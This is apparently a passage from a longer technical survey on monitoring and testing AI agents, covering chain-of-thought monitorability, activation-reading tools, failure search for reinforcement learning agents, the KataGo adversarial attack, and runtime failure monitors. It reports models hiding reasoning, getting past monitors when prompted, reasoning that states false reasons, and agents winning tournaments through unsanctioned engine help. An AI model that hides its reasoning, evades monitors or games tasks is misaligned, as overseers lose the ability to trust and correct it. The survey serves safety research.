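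The evidence on controllability is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control over their chains of thought, and took this as a good sign for monitoring. Larger models had somewhat more control, but further training and longer reasoning quickly reduced it. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Control also differs between developers' models. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

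OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can leave out a word on request may never leave out anything important on its own. Even so, the November study concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, have more control over what their reasoning shows, and are better at getting past monitors when testers tell them to try. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening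 faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers visible reasoning hard to replace, because no other method can yet do everything it does.

It may be possible to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information. If $C$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ is the output and $H$ stands for uncertainty in bits, then

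$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C).$$

If the delivery robot's model chooses each route half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about its choice. Its reasoning scores 1 if it always makes the choice clear, which removes all the uncertainty, and 0 if it is the same whichever route follows. Training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model has no monitor's verdict to work around. The method improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, including training against a monitor in one case. In models without this problem, it made unsafe responses easier to predict.

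But the reward depends on whether the text predicts the action, and text can do that while giving the wrong reason. A model that wrote "the long route is closed, so I will take the short one" before every short trip would earn the full reward even if the long route was always open. An operator would know where the robot was going but be wrong about why, and would probably misjudge what it would do after somebody put up a sign saying that the long route was open.

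### Looking inside language models

Activations become more important for understanding models if models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team had spent years trying to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how these work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. It also needs to investigate incidents, which often means finding out what a model was considering when it acted.

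A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect something that an engineer has already thought of. Newer tools for language models are meant to avoid this limit by translating activations into words. The Jacobian lens, for example, calculates how slight changes in a layer's activations would affect the model's later output. Averaging these effects over many positions in text gives a fixed rule for turning that layer's activations into a list of concepts. If a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Louvre stands, such a tool might show "France" partway through the computation, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word.

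The average is noisy. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate rule for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. This version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Anthropic already bases some of its model monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They are harder to check than the Sokoban probes, because researchers could eventually see in the game whether the agent pushed each box where the probes predicted. If a tool translates a language model's activations as "the tester will not notice", there is no comparable later event to check the translation against. Researchers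 can change those activations and see whether the model behaves differently. As with the robot and the shining tiles, a change in behaviour would show that the activations matter, but not that the words describe them correctly.

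## How trained agents fail and how to search for failures before deployment

Engineers can find an agent's failures by putting it in situations where it might go wrong and observing what it does, even if they don't understand its network or trust its written reasoning. The main difficulty is choosing the situations, because agents fail for different reasons and a search that suits one kind of failure can miss another.

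### A reward that leaves something out

An agent can do what its reward encourages and still fail, because the reward omits something the designers wanted. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a car that earns more reward the sooner it arrives, so it can earn more by driving past a stop sign. They therefore distinguish a *reward fault*, where a run earns too little reward, from a *functional fault*, where a run breaks a stated requirement regardless of its reward. Testing that checks only the reward can miss functional faults.

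Language-model agents raise the same problem. In one group of tasks in *CheatBench* (2026), an agent in a chess or Go tournament must win a game from a favourable position against a strong program presented as another model's agent. The tournament is meant to measure how well the agent itself plays, but it does not explicitly forbid help from a chess or Go engine. A tester therefore has to check how the agent won, because a win alone does not show that it did what the organisers wanted.

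### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Even with a correct reward, an agent can learn to pursue something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and made their way skilfully to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other.

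Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new conditions. To make the distinction precise, they compare two probabilities for a trajectory $\tau$. One, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, averages over policies that each pursue some reward. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages over policies of any kind, with or without a goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average over its runs,

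$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

A character that clears every obstacle on its way past the coin would meet this definition, but one that gets stuck against a wall would not. An agent that keeps its skills can also do more harm, because it can reach bad states that a clumsy agent never would.

The CoinRun agents had an actor-critic design. Instead of the coin, the actor had learned to move in a direction, while the critic had learned to value a location. An explanation based on the critic's estimates would therefore have been wrong about the actor's goal.

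Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level. The maze agent that went to the corner instead of the cheese was harder to fix, and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. But an engineer who had watched only the training levels would have had no reason to think of moving the coin or the cheese.

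### Easier games and lower scores

Agents can also fail simply because an input is unfamiliar. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested this with HackAtari, a tool that changes Atari games by editing the console's memory while they run. It can recolour objects, move the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel, or stop all the traffic in Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road.

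Most of these changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Across 15 games with one change each, people's scores rose clearly in 13, while the agents' scores fell in most. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep networks, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, although its average over a larger set of changed games was still above that of expert players. SCoBots, the agents that choose actions from readable facts about objects, lost less. Recolouring hardly affected agents of this type, but most gameplay changes did.

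Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to choose the right actions for the wrong reasons, like the Pong agents that watched the opponent's paddle. The human scores rule out that the changed games were harder, but they don't show whether the agents failed because they relied on a shortcut or because the changed games were unfamiliar. The Pong test with the hidden opponent left the same question open. The comparison also favored people, who always played the changed game last, after more practice, and could learn during their 15 minutes with it, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The study is strong evidence that a high score doesn't predict how an agent will do after a small change, but weaker evidence about why it doesn't.

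### Beating a superhuman Go program

A policy can be excellent in nearly every situation, yet an opponent may be able to steer it into one where it performs terribly. KataGo, a freely available program, plays the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, an *adversary*, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights.

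Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary lost to human amateurs.

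For most of a losing game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. An operator who relied on the agent's action values, or on a summary that used them to select important moments, would have had almost no warning.

A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer. Other people have since beaten several other Go programs in the same way. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited the weakness.

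KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The old adversary almost stopped winning, but it became effective again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first of these two alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. Each defended program in the table faced an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

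| Go program | Search steps per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

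The defences made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found it easy to protect a program against any one fixed attack. But the protection didn't extend to slight variations that people handle just as easily. If an agent passes the same tests after being retrained on known failures, that is weak evidence about failures nobody has found yet.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 test trips without a fall. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trips are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

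$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

At 50 trips a day, a fall rate of 0.3% would mean about one fall a week. In general, $n$ trips without a fall give an upper bound of roughly $3/n$ on the fall rate, so showing that the robot falls less than once in a million trips would take about 3 million such trips.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A thousand trips on dry floors give no bound on how often the robot falls on ice. Similarly, a good record in ordinary games is little evidence of how an agent will do against an opponent that chooses its positions to cause a failure.

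In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand. The agent they tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one fall. That is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

### Learning from weaker agents where to look

Their solution uses the failures of earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often:

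1. During training, record each episode's starting condition $x$, how far training had progressed, how much random noise was in the agent's actions, and whether it failed.
2. Train a network on these records to predict $f(x)$, the probability that the final agent fails from $x$.
3. To find a failure, draw many possible starting conditions (10,000 for the humanoid), run the agent only from the one with the highest $f(x)$, and repeat until it fails.
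4. To estimate the failure rate, choose conditions with a high $f(x)$ more often than they would normally occur, then correct the result for this.

The correction in step 4 is *importance sampling*. Let $p(x)$ be how often a condition occurs in normal use and $q(x)$ how often the tester chooses it, and let $c_i$ be 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate after $n$ tests is

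$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i.$$

Suppose the delivery robot falls on 10% of icy trips and never on dry ones, and that 1% of trips are icy. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary trips would produce one fall on average. If the tester makes half of the 1,000 trips icy, there will be about 50 falls. Each counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of a fall, because icy trips are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use. The estimate is $50 \times 0.02 / 1000 = 0.1\%$, which matches the true rate and uses about 50 falls instead of one.

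Choosing conditions in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$ gives the most precise estimate, if $f$ is accurate. If two conditions are equally common and one is four times as likely to cause a failure, the tester should try that one twice as often. Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, so a predictor that overestimates every risk tenfold because it was trained on weaker agents would lead to the same tests.

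Uesato and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash, driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

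The first two rows give medians over five agents. In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings in time were smaller because the predictor also takes time to train. Finding a failure was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

The predictor could also help choose which agent to deploy. Of 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never failed under random testing, which therefore couldn't rank those 36. Testing with the predictor led to a version over three times as reliable as the one random testing would have led to. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability did not rise steadily over training.

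### When earlier failures mislead

The predictor saves less testing when the goal is to estimate a failure rate than when it is to find one failure, because the tests must cover every way of failing. Suppose the robot also falls on one dry trip in 2,000, but the predictor doesn't account for this, so 999 of 1,000 tests are run on ice. The single dry test will almost certainly pass, and the estimate will leave out the dry falls. If the dry test fails, it counts as $0.99/0.001 = 990$ falls and raises the estimate by 99 percentage points. The estimate is right on average, but a single run of 1,000 tests will nearly always give one that is too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the number of tests.

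The method also relies on earlier agents having failed in similar ways to the final one. This was evidently true of falls and crashes in their two simulations, but less true of KataGo. An adversary that beat a very early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones, and one that beat the latest version did poorly against the early one. Wang and colleagues suggest that each version may have different weaknesses.

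Uesato and colleagues' search cannot find goal misgeneralisation, because it tests only starting conditions that could have occurred in training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so no agent could have gone past it, and the search would never try a level with the coin in the middle. Similarly, if a robot trained only on dry floors, its earlier versions never fell on ice. The predictor would have no such falls to learn from, and ice would not be among the conditions it ranks.

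### The most likely path to a failure

Some failures depend less on where a run starts than on what happens during it. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents a method that controls the agent's surroundings throughout a simulated run. Let $E$ be the set of states that count as failures, such as collisions, and let $a_0, \dots, a_t$ be the events the tester controls. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

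$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E,$$

which means finding the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. This is itself a sequential decision problem, so a second reinforcement learning agent can solve it. At each step, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes, this second agent chooses an event, the simulator carries it out, and the system under test responds. The simulator then reports how likely the event was and whether a failure has occurred, and the second agent's reward depends on both.

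For the delivery robot, the second agent might control puddles and passers-by. A fall caused by one puddle on the ledge would score higher than a fall that required three people to step out at once, so engineers would see the more probable failure first. Lee used the method to look for near-collisions in a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid each other. A variant searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would help an operator decide whether to install an update. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) later applied the method to self-driving cars and found more likely failures with deep reinforcement learning than with the tree search used in earlier versions.

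Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing often finds failures that no driver could have avoided, and tends to find the same types repeatedly. A crash caused by a pedestrian jumping in front of a car, for example, reveals little about the car's policy. When they added knowledge about driving to the search's reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

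Finding the most likely path to failure also doesn't give the failure rate, because a robot could have a thousand rare ways to fall that together add more to the rate than the most likely one does. Both the path and its probability depend on the simulator. If simulated floors are never icy, the search can't find a fall on ice, and if simulated people step out too often, it will rank those collisions too high.

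### Breeding failing runs

STARLA (Zolfagharian et al.) searches for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters whole episodes and keeps the best candidates. It favours episodes with low reward, episodes that a trained classifier rates as likely to fail, and episodes in which the agent's chosen action scored only slightly higher than the runner-up.

STARLA creates a new episode by joining the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a point where the agent's action values are similar. It divides each action value by a chosen width $d$ and rounds up to a whole number, and two states count as similar if these numbers match for every action. With $d = 5$, a junction where the action values for a robot's two routes are 14 and 11 counts as similar to one where they are 13 and 12. STARLA also occasionally makes a small change to a state, such as tilting the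 pole in cart-pole, and lets the agent continue from there. Finally, it runs the resulting episodes and keeps those in which the agent fails.

In cart-pole, a functional fault meant the cart running off its track. The standard reward gives a point for every step the pole stays up and has no separate penalty for leaving the track. With the same number of runs, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failing episodes, while random testing found 1,789. In another task, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, STARLA found 466 and random testing found 390.

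These gains are much smaller than those of Uesato and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. The cart-pole agent failed in about a third of the random test runs, so failures were not rare. Zolfagharian and colleagues expect failures to be far rarer in real systems, and their results don't show how STARLA would perform there. The final check is also slightly lenient. If the agent departs from the planned episode, the test gives it the planned state instead of the real one. The two states were usually close, but some of the failures may depend on the agent observing the wrong state.

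Running the simulator is often the slowest part of such searches. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes another genetic search that groups promising test cases into clusters and fits a fast approximate model to each, which reduces the number of real simulations.

### From a list of failures to conditions to avoid

Researchers can find many failures without learning what causes them. After more than a thousand lost games, people could describe KataGo's weakness well enough to teach beginners how to avoid it, but nobody knew its cause. KataGo's developer suspected its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The vision transformer does not work that way and lost to the same kind of attack, so the network's design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, in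 which a program plays only against versions of itself, but they have not confirmed this.

An operator can use a description of when an agent fails without knowing why it fails. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate STARLA's failing episodes from successful ones, using only which groups of similar states each episode passed through. One rule for cart-pole was that an episode fails if it includes groups 12 and 23 but not group 5. They interpreted this rule by looking up the typical positions and speeds in each group. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is near the right-hand end of the track and the pole leans sharply to the right. In group 5, the pole leans less and there is still room to correct it. Under this rule, the agent fails when the pole is falling towards the end of the track and the agent had no earlier chance to steady it.

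An engineer could retrain the agent on such situations or block the actions that lead to them. But the rule describes a point where the agent has no good move left, so the mistake probably came earlier. The rules also leave out the order of events, and Zolfagharian and colleagues have not yet tested whether the rules help engineers make better decisions.

In cart-pole, typically 98.75% of the episodes the rules flagged were failures, and the rules caught 98.9% of all failures, but half the episodes in this test were failures. The same rules would wrongly flag about 1.25% of successful episodes, so if only one episode in 1,000 failed, there would be 12 or 13 false alarms for every real failure, and only about 7% of the flagged episodes would fail. That may be good enough for choosing what to test next, but not for stopping the robot at every alarm. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023)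 argue in *SMARLA* for also monitoring agents during their runs, because testing before deployment can't guarantee finding every dangerous condition.

STARLA's groups have the same weakness as the policy graphs described earlier. If the robot values an icy ledge and a dry one equally, both go in the same group, and no rule based on the groups can distinguish them. If the tester also recorded the weather on each trip, the same decision tree could learn a rule about ice on the ledge from the robot's falls, even though the robot has no sensor for ice.

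## Predicting failure while an agent is running

Testing can't find every failure, so an operator also needs warnings while the delivery robot is on its way. A *runtime monitor* estimates at each step whether the current run will fail. It measures one or more *signals*, such as the agent's action values, its activations or a camera image. A model combines these into a *score* that should be higher when failure is more likely. If the score crosses a *threshold*, the monitor raises an alarm. The *response* may be to stop the robot, hand control to a person or restart the task.

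Researchers often judge the score before anyone has chosen a threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, and the failed run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie counts as half, so a monitor that gave every run the same score would get 0.50. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of failures caught against the share of successful runs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. It doesn't measure whether a warning comes in time or whether anyone can do something useful with it.

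### Learning from action values

SMARLA, the monitor developed by Zolfagharian and colleagues, needs only the agent's action values. Like their testing method STARLA, it rounds these values and groups states whose rounded values match. For cart-pole, this reduces 424,962 states to 1,659 groups. The monitor describes a run as a row of ones and zeros that shows which groups the agent has visited so far.

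A *random forest* turns this row into a probability of failure by averaging the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of runs. SMARLA updates the row and recalculates the probability after every step. The training data come from ordinary runs of the finished agent. The cart-pole data contain 2,200 runs, 215 of them unsafe, and the data for a simulated highway driver contain 4,000 runs, 222 of which ended in a collision.

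SMARLA can raise an alarm when the probability itself reaches a threshold, or when the upper or lower end of a 95% confidence interval around it does. Suppose 45 of 100 trees classify a run as unsafe. The interval is

$$0.45 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.50}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.45 \pm 0.10.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, only the rule that uses the upper end of the interval would raise an alarm. Zolfagharian and colleagues prefer this rule because it warns earliest, although it also raises more false alarms. However, the interval is a poor measure of how much evidence supports the monitor's prediction. With 10,000 trees, it would shrink to about ±0.01, even with no more failures in the training data.

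In tests on cart-pole, the underpowered car and the highway driver, SMARLA predicted safety violations accurately and with few false alarms, typically about halfway through a run. All three are small simulated tasks with few possible actions. Like STARLA, SMARLA can't distinguish an icy ledge from a dry one if the robot assigns them the same value.

During a run, the agent may also reach a group of states that never appeared in training. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent when this happens, but ignored such groups instead because they were rare in the experiments and the predictions were still usually right. A robot in an unfamiliar building might encounter many of them.

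### A limit on false alarms

Robots that follow written instructions can attempt tasks for which nobody has recorded any failures. *SAFE* presents a monitor meant to work on such tasks. The monitor is a small probe on the last layer of a vision-language-action model, trained on successful and failed runs of several tasks with one label per run. In a plot of one model's activations, those from failing runs of different tasks clustered in the same region, and one run's activations entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

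The better of the probe's two versions had an average AUROC of 0.78 on simulated tasks that were not in its training data. The best alternative, which compared activations directly with those of earlier successes and failures, scored 0.74. The probe takes less than a millisecond per step, so it barely slows the robot down.

*SAFE* chooses a threshold using *conformal prediction*, which limits false alarms without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' distribution. In the simplest version, an engineer records the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold to the 95th of these scores, counting from the lowest. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. For $n$ runs and a permitted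 false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

Using the highest score matters because a monitor can raise a false alarm at any step of a run. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent steps would interrupt 99.4% of successful runs.

A single threshold for the whole run would suit *SAFE* badly. In one of its versions, the score increases by a number between 0 and 1 at every step, so it rises even when all is well. *SAFE* therefore lets the threshold change with time $t$:

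$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful calibration runs at that point and $h_t$ is a margin. The method sets the margins so that a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

This guarantee covers only successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set could produce a threshold with more false alarms than $\alpha$ allows. And it requires *exchangeability*, which means that if someone shuffled the new run in among the calibration runs, they couldn't tell which one was new. If the engineer recorded all 99 calibration runs on dry floors, the guarantee doesn't cover runs on icy ones. Strictly, it doesn't cover *SAFE*'s own tests on new tasks either, because the calibration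 runs came from familiar tasks.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, calibrated *SAFE*'s method in ordinary scenes and then tested it on a real robot with clutter, new objects and different lighting. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. For one robot policy, F1 was 0.41, well below the 0.73 from raising an alarm on every run. Adding runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised it to 0.54. For a second policy, the same change raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

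The comparison is harsh because more than half the runs failed, which favors constant alarms, and because the scores average over nine alarm levels, some far too permissive for practical use. Still, the results show that a monitor can become worse than useless in a cluttered room. The remedy also requires the engineer to guess which changes the robot will encounter.

### Limiting missed failures as well

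Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, present a monitor called VLA-TuG that limits both false alarms and missed failures. The operator chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and the lowest acceptable share $\beta$ of failures that the monitor must flag no later than the moment they begin. A procedure called Learn-then-Test checks possible thresholds on calibration runs and accepts only those for which there is strong evidence that both targets hold:

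$$P(\text{FPR} \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \text{TPR}_{\text{early}} \ge \beta) \ge 1 - \delta$$

FPR is the false-alarm rate and $\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}$ is the share of failures flagged in time. Podolinsky and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1, so there is at most a 10% chance that the procedure accepts a threshold that breaks either limit. If no threshold passes, the procedure returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the targets. This is useful because the operator learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough for the job.

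On familiar tasks, both targets held in every experiment where VLA-TuG produced a threshold. On new tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of such experiments. Thresholds from conformal prediction met the same target in at most 21% of experiments. The comparison somewhat favors VLA-TuG because its percentages exclude the experiments where it gave no threshold, which may have been the hardest.

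### How early the warning comes

A robot's camera may show nothing wrong until an action has already begun to fail. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, looks for two signs of trouble, an unfamiliar observation and uncertainty about the next action. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to predict where the next action will lead.

ReAP first trains a detector that estimates risk from the current camera image. A second network takes the detector's internal summary of the image and the movements the robot is about to make, and predicts the summary after those movements. The detector then estimates risk from the predicted summary. The system raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk crosses its threshold.

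Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with FIPER and the simpler version of *SAFE* in simulation. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so a method that always raised an alarm would score 50%. The last three columns show how much of a failed run had passed before the first alarm, counting a missed failure as 100%.

| Robot policy and tasks | Accuracy: ReAP | FIPER | *SAFE* | First alarm: ReAP | FIPER | *SAFE* |
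|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 77.0% | 80.8% | 68.7% | 32.6% | 81.2% | 64.1% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 39.5% | 51.8% | 37.8% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 78.5% | 81.5% | 66.8% | 30.6% | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 77.9% | 59.7% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 59.0% | 71.9% |

FIPER was at least as accurate as ReAP for the first three policies, but it raised its alarms later, so ReAP's main advantage there is earlier warning. An early alarm is useful only if it is also accurate. Another method in the same tests raised its first alarm after 16% of a run, but its accuracy was 53%, barely better than always raising an alarm.

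The predictor seems to use the planned movements. When Liu and colleagues gave it movements from a different run of the same task, its performance dropped. On a real robot, ReAP was at least as accurate as the other methods in all three tasks. Its predictor added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the robot's policy needed. FIPER's checks took about 225 milliseconds, including the policy's own calculation, because FIPER samples several possible actions.

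These times don't show how much warning an operator would get. A robot that drops a plate a quarter of the way through a run may keep moving its empty gripper until the time limit. An alarm a third of the way through that run would look early in the table, but the plate would already have broken.

Measuring the real lead time requires someone to mark when each failure began. How failures are labelled also affects training. *SAFE* labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the faultless ones at the start. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) argue that this makes alarms come too early or too late, and they ask people to mark the moment of failure in the runs their detector is least certain about. Podolinsky and colleagues go further and exclude everything after that moment from training. A monitor trained on those later steps may learn to recognise a plate on the floor without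 learning to recognise the loose grip that came before it.

They tested this by measuring the area under the curve that plots failures flagged in time against false alarms, counting only false-alarm rates up to 40%. A monitor that raised random alarms at the start of runs would score 20 out of 100. On simulated tasks that required an entirely new skill, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and the stronger version of *SAFE* 30.1, so both could give some warning of new kinds of failure. On new real-robot tasks, they scored 25.8 and 25.1, little better than chance.

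### Stopping language-model agents early

Early alarms for language-model agents are usually meant to save computing power. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained linear probes on the activations of three small models as they crafted items in a text game or shopped on a simulated website, with a separate probe for each of the first six rounds of interaction. If a probe's score was too high, the run stopped.

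In the crafting game, the failures of two of the models were already fairly predictable after one round, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86. For one of the shopping agents, the AUROC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 by the third. Probes on activations predicted failure better than a model that used only visible behaviour, such as error messages and the number of words written.

A successful run has to pass every check, so adding checks can stop more successful runs. Two checks that each let 98% of successful runs through will together let through 98% if they stop the same runs and 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched for a combination of thresholds that would keep a chosen share of successful runs overall. The best configuration saved 60.2% of the generated text when that share was 90%, and 45.0% when it was 95%.

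A formal guarantee that a monitor will rarely stop successful runs requires a separate set of successful runs. To certify with 95% confidence that the monitor lets at least 99% of successful runs finish, an engineer needs at least 299 of them, even if the monitor stops none. The calculation is the same as the one for bounding an agent's failure rate after a test with no failures.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

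A monitor can achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once.

Now consider a predictor that never looks at a run. It gives every attempt at the first task a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9, their failure rates. There are ten failures and ten successes in total, which makes 100 pairs:

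| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Contribution to the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 correct |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 out of 100, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.50. An operator watching the eighth attempt at the hard task would learn nothing from its score about how it differed from the other nine.

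Larger benchmarks make this worse. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task, the overall AUROC is

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

In the example, $w$ is 0.18. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was below 0.0007, so a monitor's ability to distinguish runs of the same task had almost no effect on its overall score. In one collection, a predictor that used only the failure rates of earlier attempts reached an AUROC of 0.945.

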